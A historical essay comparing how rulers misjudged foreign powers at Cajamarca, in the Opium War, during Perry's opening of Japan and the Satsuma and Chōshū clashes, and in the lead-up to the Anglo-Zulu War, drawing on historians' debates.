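Covey argues that Cajamarca was an ambush rather than a battle. Pizarro and Atahualpa had been negotiating for weeks, and the Spaniards used the appearance of diplomacy to trap a man they considered a rebel warlord. Atahualpa had given the Spaniards drink, treating them as his subjects, and he came to the square to confirm that relationship. Finding it empty, he summoned them out, as an Inca ruler could summon his subjects. Popular books often describe Cajamarca as a battle that proved European superiority, and Covey singles out Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) for criticism.

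The evidence supports most of this. Jerez himself records that Pizarro put his artillery in the fort on the Friday, while his envoys were in the Inca camp professing friendship. That could have been a precaution by men who expected a night attack. But the next day Pizarro deliberately deceived Atahualpa by offering him supper when the horsemen were already waiting indoors.

Lamana (2005), in *Beyond Exotization and Likeness*, asks why the Spaniards did not attack at once if the ambush was ready, and why Atahualpa exposed himself to dangerous looters. He sees Cajamarca as the last in a long chain of improvised moves by people facing their own political dilemmas amid what he calls "radical uncertainty". The order to stay hidden until Atahualpa's intentions were clear fits this view, since it left Pizarro free to call off the attack. Atahualpa also had to think of his own followers. He had just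 won a civil war and had killed men for running from a horse, so he could hardly refuse to enter one of his own towns because 168 foreigners were there.

Covey and Lamana are compatible on the main point. Pizarro could have prepared a trap without being sure that he would use it.

### The ransom

Atahualpa soon offered to buy his freedom. Within two months, he would fill a room once with gold, up to a line one and a half times the height of a man, and then twice with silver. Jerez says the room was 22 feet by 17, and Hernando says it was about 35 by 17 or 18.

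During the next eight months the Spaniards controlled Atahualpa more successfully than Cortés had controlled Moctezuma. Chiefs came to pay their respects, and his generals did not try to free him. One of them, Chalcuchima, had a large army at Jauja, on the road to Cuzco, but went to Cajamarca with Hernando and became a prisoner too. The generals owed their power to Atahualpa and had no obvious replacement for him, whereas Moctezuma's people could replace him with his brother.

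Atahualpa seems to have still been thinking mainly about his civil war. According to Hernando Pizarro, he secretly ordered the killing of Huascar, whom his men were bringing north as a prisoner, because he feared the Spaniards might put Huascar back on the throne. The fear was sensible, but the killing removed the rival whom the Spaniards might have had to bargain with, and it left the empire without either brother once Atahualpa was dead.

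The ransom deal had a commitment problem. If Pizarro released Atahualpa, the Spaniards would be a few hundred men in the middle of his empire, carrying his gold and protected only by his promise. Europeans had recently seen a captive king break such a promise, when Francis I of France repudiated the treaty he had signed in captivity almost as soon as he was free. Once the gold had arrived, Pizarro no longer needed Atahualpa to deliver it, and keeping him alive gave Atahualpa's generals a reason to attack.

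The Spaniards accused Atahualpa of plotting with his commanders. Covey says they had little evidence and tried him hastily. They strangled him in July 1533, after he accepted baptism to avoid being burned alive. Better information about his plans might not have saved him, because the danger lay in what he could do once free.

### Manco Inca's rising

Pizarro then chose an Inca prince as the new ruler and, when that prince died, another named Manco. Manco belonged to the Cuzco side of the civil war, and Atahualpa's troops had been hunting him. He welcomed the Spaniards as allies, and in November 1533 they helped drive Atahualpa's army out of the capital. Like the Tlaxcalans, he had judged correctly that the strangers could help him against his enemies, but he took longer to learn what they wanted for themselves. Pizarro's brothers demanded gold from him, mistreated his family and at one point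 put him in chains.

In April 1536 Manco left Cuzco on the pretext of fetching a golden statue, and in May an enormous army surrounded the city. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held it, with their Andean allies. The attackers set the thatched roofs on fire with heated sling stones. They dug pits to trap the horses and threw weighted cords to tangle their legs. The Spaniards survived partly by recapturing the fortress above the city, where one of Pizarro's brothers was fatally wounded.

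Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui had more success in the mountains. Pizarro sent several columns from the coast to relieve Cuzco. Quizo waited until they were in narrow gorges, then blocked the way and rolled boulders down on them. He destroyed one column after another and killed well over a hundred Spaniards. The Incas also learned to use what they captured. Manco himself rode a horse, and according to Dyck, Covey's book on the conquest describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

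By then the Incas understood the Spanish very well. But when Quizo attacked Lima, the new Spanish town on the coast, he had to cross flat ground, and horsemen killed him and many of his officers. The siege of Cuzco weakened as Manco's men went home to plant their fields, and it ended in 1537 when a Spanish army returned from Chile. Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where his sons, Titu Cusi among them, kept an independent Inca state until 1572.

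Manco's rising came too late, mainly because power had shifted towards the Spaniards since 1532. Atahualpa's best generals were dead and his armies had broken up. The Spaniards could bring in more men and horses through their port at Lima, and peoples who had resented Inca rule, such as the Cañari, fought on their side. Manco's own faction had spent three years helping the Spaniards settle.

### Capability, intention or convention?

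Atahualpa knew that the Spaniards stole and chained chiefs, and he told Valverde that he knew who they were and what they had come for. He seems to have taken them for robbers who might become useful subjects. He probably never considered that they claimed his empire was already theirs, but what he knew was reason enough to keep away from them.

Atahualpa also had some reason to rely on conventions. According to Pizarro's messenger, Atahualpa's court spared him because its own ambassadors were in the Spanish camp and would have been killed in return. Both sides could understand that rule without a common history, since each held people the other wanted back. Atahualpa may have asked for a Spaniard before entering the town for the same reason, but a single soldier was poor security for an emperor. Pizarro knew what it meant to promise a guest friendship, but he broke his word because nobody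 there could punish him once he held Atahualpa.

Atahualpa misjudged what the Spaniards could do, and this did the most damage because it made the other dangers seem unimportant. He could tolerate hostile guests and do without a reliable guarantee as long as he thought they could not hurt him. He had good information about their numbers, but he did not understand what sixty horsemen could do to an unarmed crowd in a walled square, or realize that they would dare to try.

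Quizo's victories show that a different decision in 1532 could have stopped Pizarro. Quizo faced the same weapons and fought on the kind of ground that Hernando had been relieved to find undefended. But stopping Pizarro would not have kept the Spaniards out for long. In December 1532, barely a month after the ambush, Pizarro learned that six more ships had reached the coast with 150 men and 84 horses.

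## Perry and the opening of Japan, 1853 to 1864

Atahualpa let the Spaniards into Cajamarca without knowing what other Spaniards had done in Mexico. The Japanese officials who met Commodore Matthew Perry's four American warships in July 1853 knew much more about what they were facing. They had been reading about China's defeat by Britain for more than ten years, and the Dutch had told them a year earlier that Perry was coming. They did not want him there, but they signed a treaty with him in March 1854 without either side having fired on the other.

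The shogun, a hereditary military ruler from the Tokugawa family, governed Japan from Edo (now Tokyo) through a council of senior lords. Historians call his government the shogunate. The emperor lived in Kyoto and had little power, although in theory the shogun ruled on his behalf. About 260 lords ran their own domains and kept their own soldiers.

### What the Dutch told Japan

The shogunate allowed no Europeans except the Dutch to trade with Japan, and it confined them to Deshima, a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour. Japan also had contact with its neighbours. *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* (Matsukata, 2011) describes four "gates" through which goods and news came in: the Satsuma domain dealt with the Ryukyu Islands, Tsushima with Korea, Matsumae with the Ainu people of the north, and Nagasaki with Chinese and Dutch merchants.

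From 1641 the Dutch had to supply news as well as goods. When one of their ships arrived, Japanese interpreters questioned the head of the trading post about events abroad and sent a report to Edo. Officials along the way often changed or dropped parts of it. In 1840 the Dutch added a special yearly report on the war in China, and the shogunate told Nagasaki to send the Dutch original along with the translation. A Dutch colonial official argued in 1843 that this information was the main reason the shogunate tolerated foreign merchants.

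The shogunate also had some practice dealing with hostile strangers. After it turned away the Russian envoy Nikolai Rezanov, who had arrived in 1804, two Russian ships attacked Sakhalin and other islands. Japanese officials seized a Russian captain in 1811, the Russians seized a Japanese merchant, and the two sides exchanged them in 1813. But in 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal lords to drive off foreign ships by force. In 1837 shore batteries fired on the Morrison, an unarmed American merchant ship that was trying to bring home seven shipwrecked Japanese. Many Japanese thought the ship was British.

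### China and Britain misjudge each other

British merchants had traded at Canton, in southern China, for more than a century before the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, so the war was not a first encounter. But the two governments knew very little about each other's strength. In 1839 the emperor sent an official named Lin Zexu to Canton to stop the illegal opium trade, and Lin forced the British to hand over more than 20,000 chests of opium. Charles Elliot, the British trade superintendent, had promised the merchants that their government would compensate them, which gave the government a reason to make China pay.

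Lin respected British warships but thought the British would be weak on land. He told the emperor that their soldiers wrapped their legs so tightly that they could hardly bend them. He also believed that foreigners could not do without Chinese tea and rhubarb, and that China could therefore force them to submit by stopping trade.

The emperor's officials hid their defeats, so he did not learn of these mistakes. When two British warships wrecked several Chinese war junks in November 1839, he received a report of a victory. In May 1841 his relative Yishan paid the British six million dollars not to attack Canton, then reported that they had begged for permission to trade. The emperor believed the danger had passed and ordered troops home from the coast to save money. Weeks later a new British fleet attacked Xiamen. In 1842 he was still asking whether a land route led from Britain to his western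 territories.

The British also misjudged the war. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, expected that seizing the island of Zhoushan and blockading the coast would soon bring China to terms, but the emperor kept fighting, and disease killed hundreds of the British garrison on the island. In January 1841 Elliot and a Chinese negotiator agreed on terms, but both governments rejected them because each thought it could get better ones. The British won only after they advanced up the Yangtze and cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. In the Treaty of Nanjing of August 1842, China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports.

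Accurate reports would probably have led the emperor to negotiate seriously in 1841, but they would not have settled the dispute over opium, which British traders wanted to keep selling and he wanted to ban.

### Japan changes its orders

Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had studied Dutch gunnery, petitioned the shogunate to modernise its artillery as soon as he heard how badly China was doing. In 1841 he demonstrated Western drill and cannon near Edo. In July 1842 Pieter Bik, the new head of the Dutch post, reported that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports when the war ended. On 28 August, the day before Britain and China signed their treaty, the shogunate withdrew the order of 1825 and told officials to give foreign ships firewood, water and food and send them away.

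The shogunate wanted to reduce the risk of a clash, and it expected the Dutch to tell other countries about the change. Pierre Merkus, governor-general of the Dutch East Indies, feared that other powers would take the order as a sign that Japan was ready to open its ports, and that ships might arrive with false hopes and end up fighting. The outgoing head of the Dutch post confessed that Japanese politics were "a riddle that I cannot solve". The Dutch colonial minister therefore kept the order quiet until he knew what the Japanese meant by it. The National Diet Library's *Tracing the History* dates the Dutch announcement to Western countries to 1847, five years after the order.

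The Dutch king, Willem II, wrote the shogun a letter that reached Nagasaki in August 1844. He described the war in China and warned that steamships were bringing countries closer together, so a country that tried to stay apart would make enemies. He advised the shogun to soften his laws against foreigners.

Historians disagree about what the king wanted. McOmie, in *American Eyewitness Accounts of bakumatsu Japan, 1842-1846*, takes the letter as a real recommendation to open the ports to other Western countries. Matsukata finds no such aim in the Dutch records and argues that the Dutch mainly wanted to learn whether the shogunate understood what was happening in Asia and whether it meant to let in their competitors. Her account better explains why the letter lacked practical advice on opening the country and why Dutch officials were not upset when the answer was no. In 1845 the shogunate's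 councillors replied that ancestral law prevented any change and asked the king not to write again.

That law was less fixed than the councillors suggested. *幕末期における「開国」認識* (Shimamura 嶋村, 2023), a study of Japanese ideas about "opening the country", discusses two scholars, Matsumoto Tokizō and Ōtsuki Bankei, who wanted to allow more trade as part of coastal defence. They saw no conflict with ancestral law, since Japan already had a category of trading countries and could add more countries to it.

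In 1852 the Dutch gave a much more specific warning. Jan Hendrik Donker Curtius, who had just taken charge at Deshima, reported that the Americans were sending a squadron to demand a treaty, and named Perry and several of his ships. Abe Masahiro, the chief councillor, told a few lords but made few preparations. Many officials suspected a Dutch trick, especially as Donker Curtius was offering a treaty of his own. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the Dutch stood to gain from that treaty and the British attack they had predicted ten years earlier had not come.

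### What Perry learned from Biddle

Americans had visited Edo Bay before Perry. In 1845 the whaling captain Mercator Cooper arrived there with shipwrecked Japanese he had rescued. According to McOmie, the Japanese surrounded his ship with three rings of guard boats, almost a thousand by the Americans' estimate. An interpreter drew a sword across his throat to show that the crew must not land, and the Americans understood. The officials gave Cooper wood, water and rice, refused payment and told him never to return. When he asked whether he should have let the castaways die, the governor replied that the shogun would have preferred that to a visit from strangers.

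Commodore James Biddle came to Japan in July 1846 with two warships to ask for trade. He had orders to avoid giving offence, so he let guard boats surround his ships and let officials and other visitors come aboard. When he went across to a Japanese vessel to collect the shogunate's answer, a guard struck or pushed him. Biddle accepted an apology and asked only that the Japanese deal with the man under their own laws. The shogunate refused to trade, and Japanese boats towed his becalmed ships out of the bay.

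Biddle had meant to show goodwill and self-control. But American sailors imprisoned in Japan two years later reported that when they threatened their guards with revenge, the guards answered that a common soldier had struck an American commander and nothing had come of it. In 1849 Commander James Glynn sailed through the guard boats at Nagasaki and demanded the sailors' release. The Japanese handed them over within days.

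Perry studied both visits while preparing for his own and decided that courtesy without a show of strength looked like weakness in Japan. He would let no guard boats surround him and would talk only to officials of the highest rank. He also avoided Nagasaki, where the Dutch could interfere and officials had long practice in sending foreigners away. The Russian admiral Yevfimy Putyatin followed the rules and went to Nagasaki in August 1853, but did not get a treaty until February 1855. This does not prove that Perry was right, because Putyatin also had to hide from British and French warships during the Crimean War.

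### Four ships at Uraga

Perry anchored off Uraga, at the mouth of Edo Bay, on 8 July 1853 with two steam frigates and two sailing ships, their guns ready. His crew drove off the guard boats, and he stayed in his cabin and refused to see anyone. The next day Kayama Eizaemon, a police official, came aboard claiming to be the governor of Uraga. Each side therefore presented the other with a staged version of its authority.

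*S. Wells Williams' Contribution to the Opening of Japan* (Yabuki, 2017) recounts that Kayama asked why the Americans needed four ships to deliver one letter. The interpreters replied that the letter was important because it was from the president. Kayama told them to go to Nagasaki. Perry answered that if nobody suitable came to receive the letter, he would land with enough men to deliver it himself. He sent boats to survey the bay, with a warship behind them.

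The two sides talked through Dutch. Perry's interpreter translated between English and Dutch, and a Japanese interpreter translated between Dutch and Japanese. S. Wells Williams, an American missionary who had been on the Morrison in 1837, had learned Japanese from castaways and could follow much of what was said, but he did not trust himself to negotiate in it. The two sides also used Chinese for documents, which educated Japanese could read.

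The Americans were surprised by how much their visitors knew. Japanese officials found Washington and New York on a globe and asked about the route Americans were building across Panama. Perry knew far less about Japan. President Millard Fillmore had addressed his letter to the "Emperor", meaning the shogun.

On 14 July Perry landed with about 300 men on a beach at Kurihama, where several thousand Japanese soldiers were waiting. Two officials took the letter without speaking. In a written receipt, they told Perry that they were accepting it against Japanese law and that the Americans could now leave. Perry promised to return in the spring and sailed three days later.

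Fillmore asked for kind treatment of shipwrecked Americans, a port where ships could buy coal and provisions, and trade, which he suggested opening for five or ten years as an experiment. MIT Visualizing Cultures describes these demands as relatively modest on the surface. Perry added his own letter, warning that he would return to Edo "with a much larger force" if Japan did not agree.

Perry's warning was stronger in some Japanese translations than in others. Yabuki prints the ones that officials made from the Dutch and Chinese versions of the American texts. In the translation from Dutch, Perry hoped that the government would accept his peaceful proposals before he returned with more ships. In the one from Chinese, a treaty would keep the two countries from war, and without one a great fleet would come the next year. Anyone who read both would have known that the message was more threatening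 than the translation from Dutch suggested.

### The white flags

According to a Japanese document whose account is disputed, Perry made a much cruder threat, sending a note with two white flags. In the note, he reportedly accused Japan of a crime against Heaven for abandoning its own castaways and promised war and certain defeat. When the Japanese wanted peace, they were to raise the flags, and the Americans would stop firing and withdraw.

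*Perry's "White Flags" Revisited* (Miwa, 2015) describes how historians came to disagree over whether this note was genuine. It appeared in an official collection of documents in 1910, and Miwa relied on it in the 1990s, partly because a colleague at the institute that published it vouched for it. In 2001 Miyaji Masato, a former director of the same institute, declared it a fake. Miyaji challenged its defenders to show who on Perry's ships could have written such old-fashioned literary Japanese. Yabuki suggests Williams, because he thinks the note's concern for castaways sounds more like an American missionary than a Japanese forger. But Williams had little confidence in his own Japanese.

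History News Network's *The Japanese Textbook that Gets American History Wrong* points out that the United States National Archives hold no such letter by Perry. It adds that the 1910 editors marked the document as doubtful, whereas Miwa believed that their mark vouched for it. But Perry would have had reason to leave such a threat out of his published report, since Fillmore had ordered him to keep the peace, and Miwa shows that Perry edited the report carefully.

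The white flag story did circulate early. Tokugawa Nariaki, the retired lord of Mito and a relative of the shogun, complained about the flags in his advice to the shogunate. Irokawa Minaka, a soy sauce merchant who collected news from travellers, wrote that he would treat the story as a rumour until he heard it from reliable samurai. Miyaji pointed to another document, which records one of Perry's officers saying something similar aloud. The letter is therefore probably a forgery based on a real conversation. The Americans also flew white flags on their survey boats, so they would have had to explain what the flags meant. Tasman's crew, by contrast, could not ask about the white flag they saw in Golden Bay.

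### Abe asks for advice

The shogun Ieyoshi died within days of Perry's departure, leaving a sickly heir, and Abe still had to answer Perry. In August 1853 Abe circulated translations of the American letters and asked for opinions from the lords, the shogun's retainers and even commoners. The shogunate had never publicly sought such advice in its 250 years of rule. About 700 people replied, including some 250 lords.

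In a commonly cited count of 61 surviving replies, 19 favoured accepting the American demands and 19 opposed them. Fourteen were vague and mainly expressed worry about war, seven suggested temporary concessions, and two accepted any decision. But some men who gave different advice shared the aim of arming Japan. Ii Naosuke, who later became the shogun's chief minister, wanted Japan to trade for a while, build a navy with the proceeds and then perhaps close the country again. Shimazu Nariakira, the lord of Satsuma, advised keeping the Americans waiting for three years while Japan armed. Katsu Kaishū, a minor retainer, proposed paying for warships with the profits of trade.

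Nariaki had the most warlike reputation. He argued that the shogunate should prepare the whole country for war, because people who expected peace would never make sacrifices. But he also suggested that the officials in charge of coastal defence should keep the word "peace" to themselves. He seems to have understood that Japan might have to settle, but wanted the public to expect a fight.

Almost nobody who knew the military situation thought Japan could win at sea. Edo had about a million inhabitants and received much of its rice by ship, so a few steamers at the mouth of the bay could have starved it. The shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships and began to construct island forts near the city. Irokawa learned from a man transporting timber that some coastal batteries held tree trunks in place of guns.

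Abe did not get the agreement he wanted. He had also shown the lords that the shogunate was unsure of itself and that their views on foreign policy mattered, and they kept expressing them.

### The Treaty of Kanagawa

Perry returned in February 1854, earlier than he had promised, because he worried about the Russians. Columbia University puts his fleet at six ships with more than 100 guns, and more ships joined him later. The two sides argued for weeks about where to meet and settled on Yokohama, then a fishing village.

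The chief Japanese negotiator was Hayashi Akira, the head of the shogunate's Confucian academy. In the Japanese record of their first meeting, Perry accused Japan of cruelty to castaways, mentioned that his country had recently taken Mexico's capital, and claimed that he could bring a hundred warships within twenty days. His government could not have sent nearly that many. Hayashi calmly denied the cruelty and agreed to help ships in distress. He then said that trade was a matter of profit and had nothing to do with saving lives, so Perry should be satisfied now that he had achieved what he called his main purpose. After some thought, Perry dropped the demand for trade.

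Japan and the United States signed the treaty on 31 March. Japan promised to help shipwrecked Americans and to sell supplies at two ports, Shimoda at once and Hakodate a year later. Both were a long way from Edo by land. The United States would also receive any privilege that Japan later gave another country.

The bargaining range was wide, because granting what Perry most needed would have harmed Japan much less than a war. War would also have been difficult for Perry. He had orders to use force only in self-defence or in response to violence against his men, and Yabuki notes that his ships needed coal and water and were very far from home. The Japanese did not know his orders, so his threats worked better than they would have if Abe had known. In this case private information helped the side making threats and did not lead to war.

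Abe still had to worry that one concession would lead to others, as the Finns did when Stalin asked for islands. But in Fearon's model, the side with reason to fight early is the one that expects to grow weaker. Most of Abe's advisers thought Japan was at its weakest in 1853 and could catch up if it had time to buy ships and learn gunnery, so it made sense to give Perry a little and wait.

### Two texts and a surprise at Shimoda

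Hayashi and his colleagues signed only the Japanese version of the treaty, and Perry signed only the English one. The interpreters and scholars on each side compared and signed versions in Dutch and Chinese.

Shimizu (清水), in *『日米和親条約』諸言語版の本文をめぐって*, compares all of these versions. Article 11 of the English and Dutch texts allowed an American consul to come to Shimoda after eighteen months if either government thought it necessary. The Chinese text required both governments to find it necessary, and the Japanese text was vaguer but leaned toward requiring both. Under Article 12, the two governments had to exchange ratified copies within eighteen months according to the English and Dutch texts, but after eighteen months according to the Chinese and Japanese ones.

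In August 1856 Townsend Harris arrived in Shimoda as American consul. The dismayed local officials said a consul should come only if both countries wanted one, and asked him to leave and come back later. Harris refused and moved into a temple, and the quarrel ended there. The shogunate had little to gain from fighting over one unwelcome diplomat, and Harris could point to a treaty text that its own interpreter had signed. By contrast, a difference between the two texts of the Treaty of Wuchale later helped bring Italy and Ethiopia to war.

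Shimizu shows that the shogunate also had its own Japanese translation of the Dutch text, which gave Article 11 correctly, although historians usually call the article a mistranslation. A dictionary that reflects what the interpreters knew translates the Dutch phrase in the article as choosing one of two. Somebody in the government could therefore have known what Perry had obtained. The negotiators may have been careless under pressure, or may have preferred a Japanese text that made the concession look smaller to their superiors. The councillors examined the wording closely enough to ask why the Japanese text used a weighty word for "peace" where the Chinese had a milder one for "friendship", and the negotiators assured them that the difference hardly mattered.

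The two sides also disagreed about whether the treaty allowed trade. Article 7 let Americans exchange money and goods at the open ports under local rules. ADEAC's *条文の解釈をめぐって*, an account of early disputes at Hakodate, describes a German merchant, Lühdorf, who arrived there in 1855 on a ship flying the American flag. He cited the article when he tried to sell sugar, mirrors, cloth and pistols. Japanese officials replied that they had opened the port only to supply ships, and refused even to barter.

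### Who could sign for Japan

Harris wanted a full commercial treaty. In 1857 he travelled to Edo, where he met the shogun and lectured the shogun's officials on diplomacy and the state of the world. By then Britain was fighting China again, and Harris warned the chief councillor, Hotta Masayoshi, that Japan would get better terms from one man without soldiers than from a British fleet. In July 1858 the shogunate signed a treaty that opened more ports to trade, and treaties with the Dutch, Russians, British and French followed within months.

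Hotta had asked the emperor to approve the American treaty, probably expecting a formality, but the emperor refused. Ii Naosuke's government signed it anyway. Many samurai considered this a crime, and some began to kill foreigners and the officials who dealt with them. Assassins killed Ii in 1860.

Fukuoka (福岡, 2022), in *日本の主権者は誰なのか* ("Who Was the Sovereign of Japan?"), argues that until about 1862 most Western diplomats did not understand that many Japanese thought the shogunate had no right to sign the treaties. The shogunate hid the emperor's refusal from them. Harris seems to have guessed, but he kept quiet. The diplomats therefore tried to make the shogunate enforce the treaties. Like the Allies who took Motono for the whole Japanese government in 1918, they were mistaken about the players. Once they understood, they began to seek the emperor's approval, which he gave in 1865, when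 their warships were anchored near Osaka.

### Kagoshima and Shimonoseki

The shogunate accepted in 1854 that Japan could not drive the foreigners out, but it could not convince everyone else. In the early 1860s the slogan "expel the barbarians" was popular with samurai who had never faced a Western warship. Two powerful domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Chōshū, then fought Western warships themselves.

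In September 1862 the father of Satsuma's young lord was travelling near Yokohama with a large escort. Four British riders failed to get out of the way, and his guards killed one of them, a merchant named Charles Richardson. The samurai thought the riders had unbearably insulted a great lord, but the British considered the killing a murder on a public road. Britain demanded money from the shogunate and Satsuma, and the execution of the killers. The shogunate paid, but Satsuma refused.

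Seven British warships reached Kagoshima, Satsuma's capital, in August 1863. Edward Neale, the British diplomat in charge, had three of the domain's steamers seized to speed up negotiations. Satsuma's gunners responded by opening fire during a storm, much as Cook's attempt to take a king hostage had provoked an attack. Ernest Satow, a young interpreter with the fleet, recalled that the flagship was slow to fire back because boxes of the shogunate's indemnity money blocked the door to its ammunition. The British burned the three steamers and a large part of the town, but they lost thirteen men, including the flagship's captain, and left without the money they had demanded from Satsuma.

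Both sides could call this a success, and both became more careful. Satsuma agreed to pay before the end of the year, with money borrowed from the shogunate, and asked the British to help it buy a warship. In 1865 it secretly sent students to Britain.

Chōshū gave up fighting foreigners only after a heavier defeat. Under pressure from the imperial court, the shogun had named 25 June 1863 as the day for expelling foreigners. He intended only to open talks about closing ports, but Chōshū chose to take the date literally. Its batteries fired on American, French and Dutch ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, an important route to the Inland Sea. In July an American warship sank two of the domain's ships, and French sailors landed and destroyed a battery. Chōshū's men rebuilt the defences and kept the strait closed for another year.

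In 1863 Chōshū secretly sent five young men to study in England. Two of them, Itō Hirobumi and Inoue Kaoru, read in a newspaper that the Western powers were planning an attack. They hurried home to warn their superiors that Chōshū could not win and that Britain was far stronger than anyone in the domain imagined. The leaders listened but did not open the Shimonoseki Strait. Accurate information from trusted members of their own side did not change their decision, perhaps because admitting it was true would have meant facing angry samurai who had promised to die for the emperor.

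In September 1864 seventeen British, French, Dutch and American ships bombarded Chōshū's batteries. Landing parties captured them and carried off the guns. Chōshū made peace within days and agreed to let ships through. Its negotiator was Takasugi Shinsaku, a samurai who had visited Shanghai in 1862 and been shocked to see Chinese people giving way to foreigners in their own city. He argued that Chōshū had only obeyed the emperor and the shogun. The Western powers accepted this insofar as they demanded the indemnity of three million dollars from the shogunate.

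Satsuma and Chōshū were already aware of Western power before the bombardments. Satsuma had been casting modern cannon since the early 1850s, and Chōshū sent students to England in the same months that it fired on foreign ships. Some Chōshū leaders had used the call for expulsion to embarrass the shogunate. But the people who wanted to learn from the West had been losing the argument at home, and after 1864 hardly anyone in either domain proposed fighting Western fleets. In terms of differing priors, the battles were evidence that nobody could explain away, although Chōshū had explained away the smaller defeats of 1863.

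The bombardments were also limited. The Western powers wanted an open strait and payment, and they left once they had agreement on both, so Satsuma and Chōshū could use what they had learned. In 1865 Satsuma helped Chōshū buy thousands of modern rifles through a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki, and the next year Chōshū defeated the shogun's army. The two domains overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name in 1868. Within weeks their new government told the foreign diplomats that it would keep the treaties.

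## Invaders who underestimated their opponents: Zululand, 1879, and Ethiopia, 1896

The Japanese gave way to Perry because they had a fairly good idea of what his ships could do. In Zululand and Ethiopia, the industrial power misjudged its opponent and lost a major battle as a result. Neither war was a first encounter in the strict sense. Britain had ruled Natal, just across the Thukela river from the Zulu kingdom, since the 1840s, and Italy had made a treaty with the Ethiopian emperor Menelik when he was still a regional king. But the Zulu had not fought white opponents for forty-one years, and the Italians had fought only Ethiopian regional armies.

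### Frere's ultimatum

Sir Bartle Frere became British High Commissioner in southern Africa in 1877. His task was to form a confederation of the region's British colonies and the republics of the Boers, white farmers mostly of Dutch descent. That April Theophilus Shepstone, a Natal official, annexed one of those republics, the Transvaal. Shepstone had long supported the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, in a dispute with the Transvaal over grazing land, but once he governed the Transvaal he supported its claims instead.

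The Zulu asked Natal to arbitrate eighteen times between 1861 and 1876, according to Colenbrander in *An Imperial High Commissioner and the Making of a War*. In 1878 Sir Henry Bulwer, who governed Natal, finally appointed a commission, which decided largely in favour of the Zulu. Frere had expected it to support the Transvaal. He withheld the report for more than five months and announced the decision on 11 December 1878, the day his representatives gave the Zulu an ultimatum.

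Some of Frere's demands concerned border incidents. He wanted 500 cattle and the surrender of the chief Sihayo's brother and three sons, who had seized two of Sihayo's runaway wives in Natal and killed them in Zululand. He wanted another 100 cattle because some Zulu had held two British surveyors for an hour and a half. But he also told Cetshwayo to disband his army and stop controlling when his subjects married. Zulu men served the king in regiments and usually needed his permission to marry until they were about thirty-five. Ending this system would have taken away most of Cetshwayo's power and left the kingdom defenceless.

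Cetshwayo collected up to 1,000 cattle, more than Frere had asked for, but bad weather, lack of time and British cattle raids kept the herd from reaching the border. He probably never meant to hand over Sihayo's relatives, which would have angered a powerful chief and many young warriors. On 23 December the British received a report that Cetshwayo would fight only if they attacked him.

### Did Frere believe what he said?

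Frere told London that Cetshwayo was organising African rulers against the whites. There was a little truth in this. According to Laband (1998), in *Zulu Strategic and Tactical Options in the Face of the British Invasion*, Cetshwayo did send envoys in 1878 to seek help against a British attack, but he found none. The Swazi and the Tsonga to his north wanted Zulu power broken, the Sotho and Mpondo turned him down, and talks with the Pedi of the Transvaal came to nothing. Frere also blamed him for a raid by Mbilini, an exiled Swazi prince whom Cetshwayo hardly controlled. Frere was making the mistake Jervis describes, of seeing a single plan behind the actions of several people.

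Frere had better information and did not use it. Bulwer had told him that Cetshwayo was not about to attack anyone. British commanders had been preparing for a Zulu war since April 1878, months before the border incidents cited in the ultimatum. Colenbrander therefore treats the incidents as pretexts. He thinks Frere's real problem was the Transvaal, where the Boers resented annexation and might rebel if Britain gave the disputed land to the Zulu. According to History Today's *Sir Bartle Frere and the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879*, Frere had nightmares about a Boer revolt and a Zulu war breaking out at the same time.

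The National Army Museum says that the confederation policy required Frere to gain control of Zululand, but Lord Carnarvon, the colonial secretary who devised the policy, had not planned to annex the kingdom by force. In late 1878 the Cabinet strongly opposed a war. The Colonial Office received a copy of the ultimatum on 2 January 1879, nine days before it expired. No telegraph cable yet reached southern Africa, so it was too late to stop Frere. Historians still argue over how far he set out to deceive his superiors. Dominy (1993), in *'Frere's War'?*, revises the historian Colin Webb's earlier account and places the attack on the Zulu within Frere's wider plans for the Transvaal.

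### Cetshwayo's plan

Laband shows that Cetshwayo had a clear plan based on good information, although Donald Morris, whose *The Washing of the Spears* is still the best-known history of the war, thought he had none. Cetshwayo's spies in Natal, the Transvaal and Delagoa Bay, on the coast to the north, told him how strong the British were and where they meant to cross. Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had 17,929 men, including 5,476 British regulars, and planned to send three main columns towards oNdini, the royal capital, which the British called Ulundi. About 29,000 Zulu turned out to meet them.

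John Dunn, a white trader whom Cetshwayo had made a chief, had told him that Britain's resources were limitless. Cetshwayo therefore wanted a short war inside his own borders. He planned to defeat the strongest British column, threaten Natal without entering it, and negotiate before reinforcements arrived. He told his commanders not to attack entrenched positions. In 1838 the Zulu had won three battles in the open, two against the Boers and one against the Boers' allies from Port Natal, but lost heavily when they charged a laager, a defensive ring of wagons. Cetshwayo also seems to have told his chief general, Ntshingwayo, to send chiefs to talk to the British before fighting them.

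The historian Jeff Guy asked why the Zulu did not wage a guerrilla war instead. Laband answers that Zulu soldiers were also farmers and herders, so they could not stay away for long. He adds that families hiding in caves and forests would soon have run out of food while the British burned their homes and took their cattle.

Another historian, Norman Etherington, asked why the Zulu had not changed their tactics, as the Sotho and Pedi had done after decades of fighting against guns. The Zulu had guns themselves. Laband estimates some 20,000, though World History Encyclopedia's *Anglo-Zulu War* says they had only spears. Most were obsolete muzzle-loaders, which warriors fired once and threw aside before charging with a stabbing spear. None of the younger regiments had fought white troops, and their elders' victories in 1838 suggested that a mass attack would succeed if the enemy had no wagons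 or walls to hide behind. But the British infantry now had the Martini-Henry, a breech-loading rifle that fired much faster and more accurately than the Boers' muskets of 1838.

### What Chelmsford expected

Chelmsford's beliefs came largely from a war he had just won against the Xhosa in the eastern Cape. His troops had spent months hunting the Xhosa through thick bush. When the Xhosa charged a prepared position at Centane in February 1878, rifle fire quickly drove them off. Chelmsford concluded that his main difficulty would be getting the Zulu to fight in the open.

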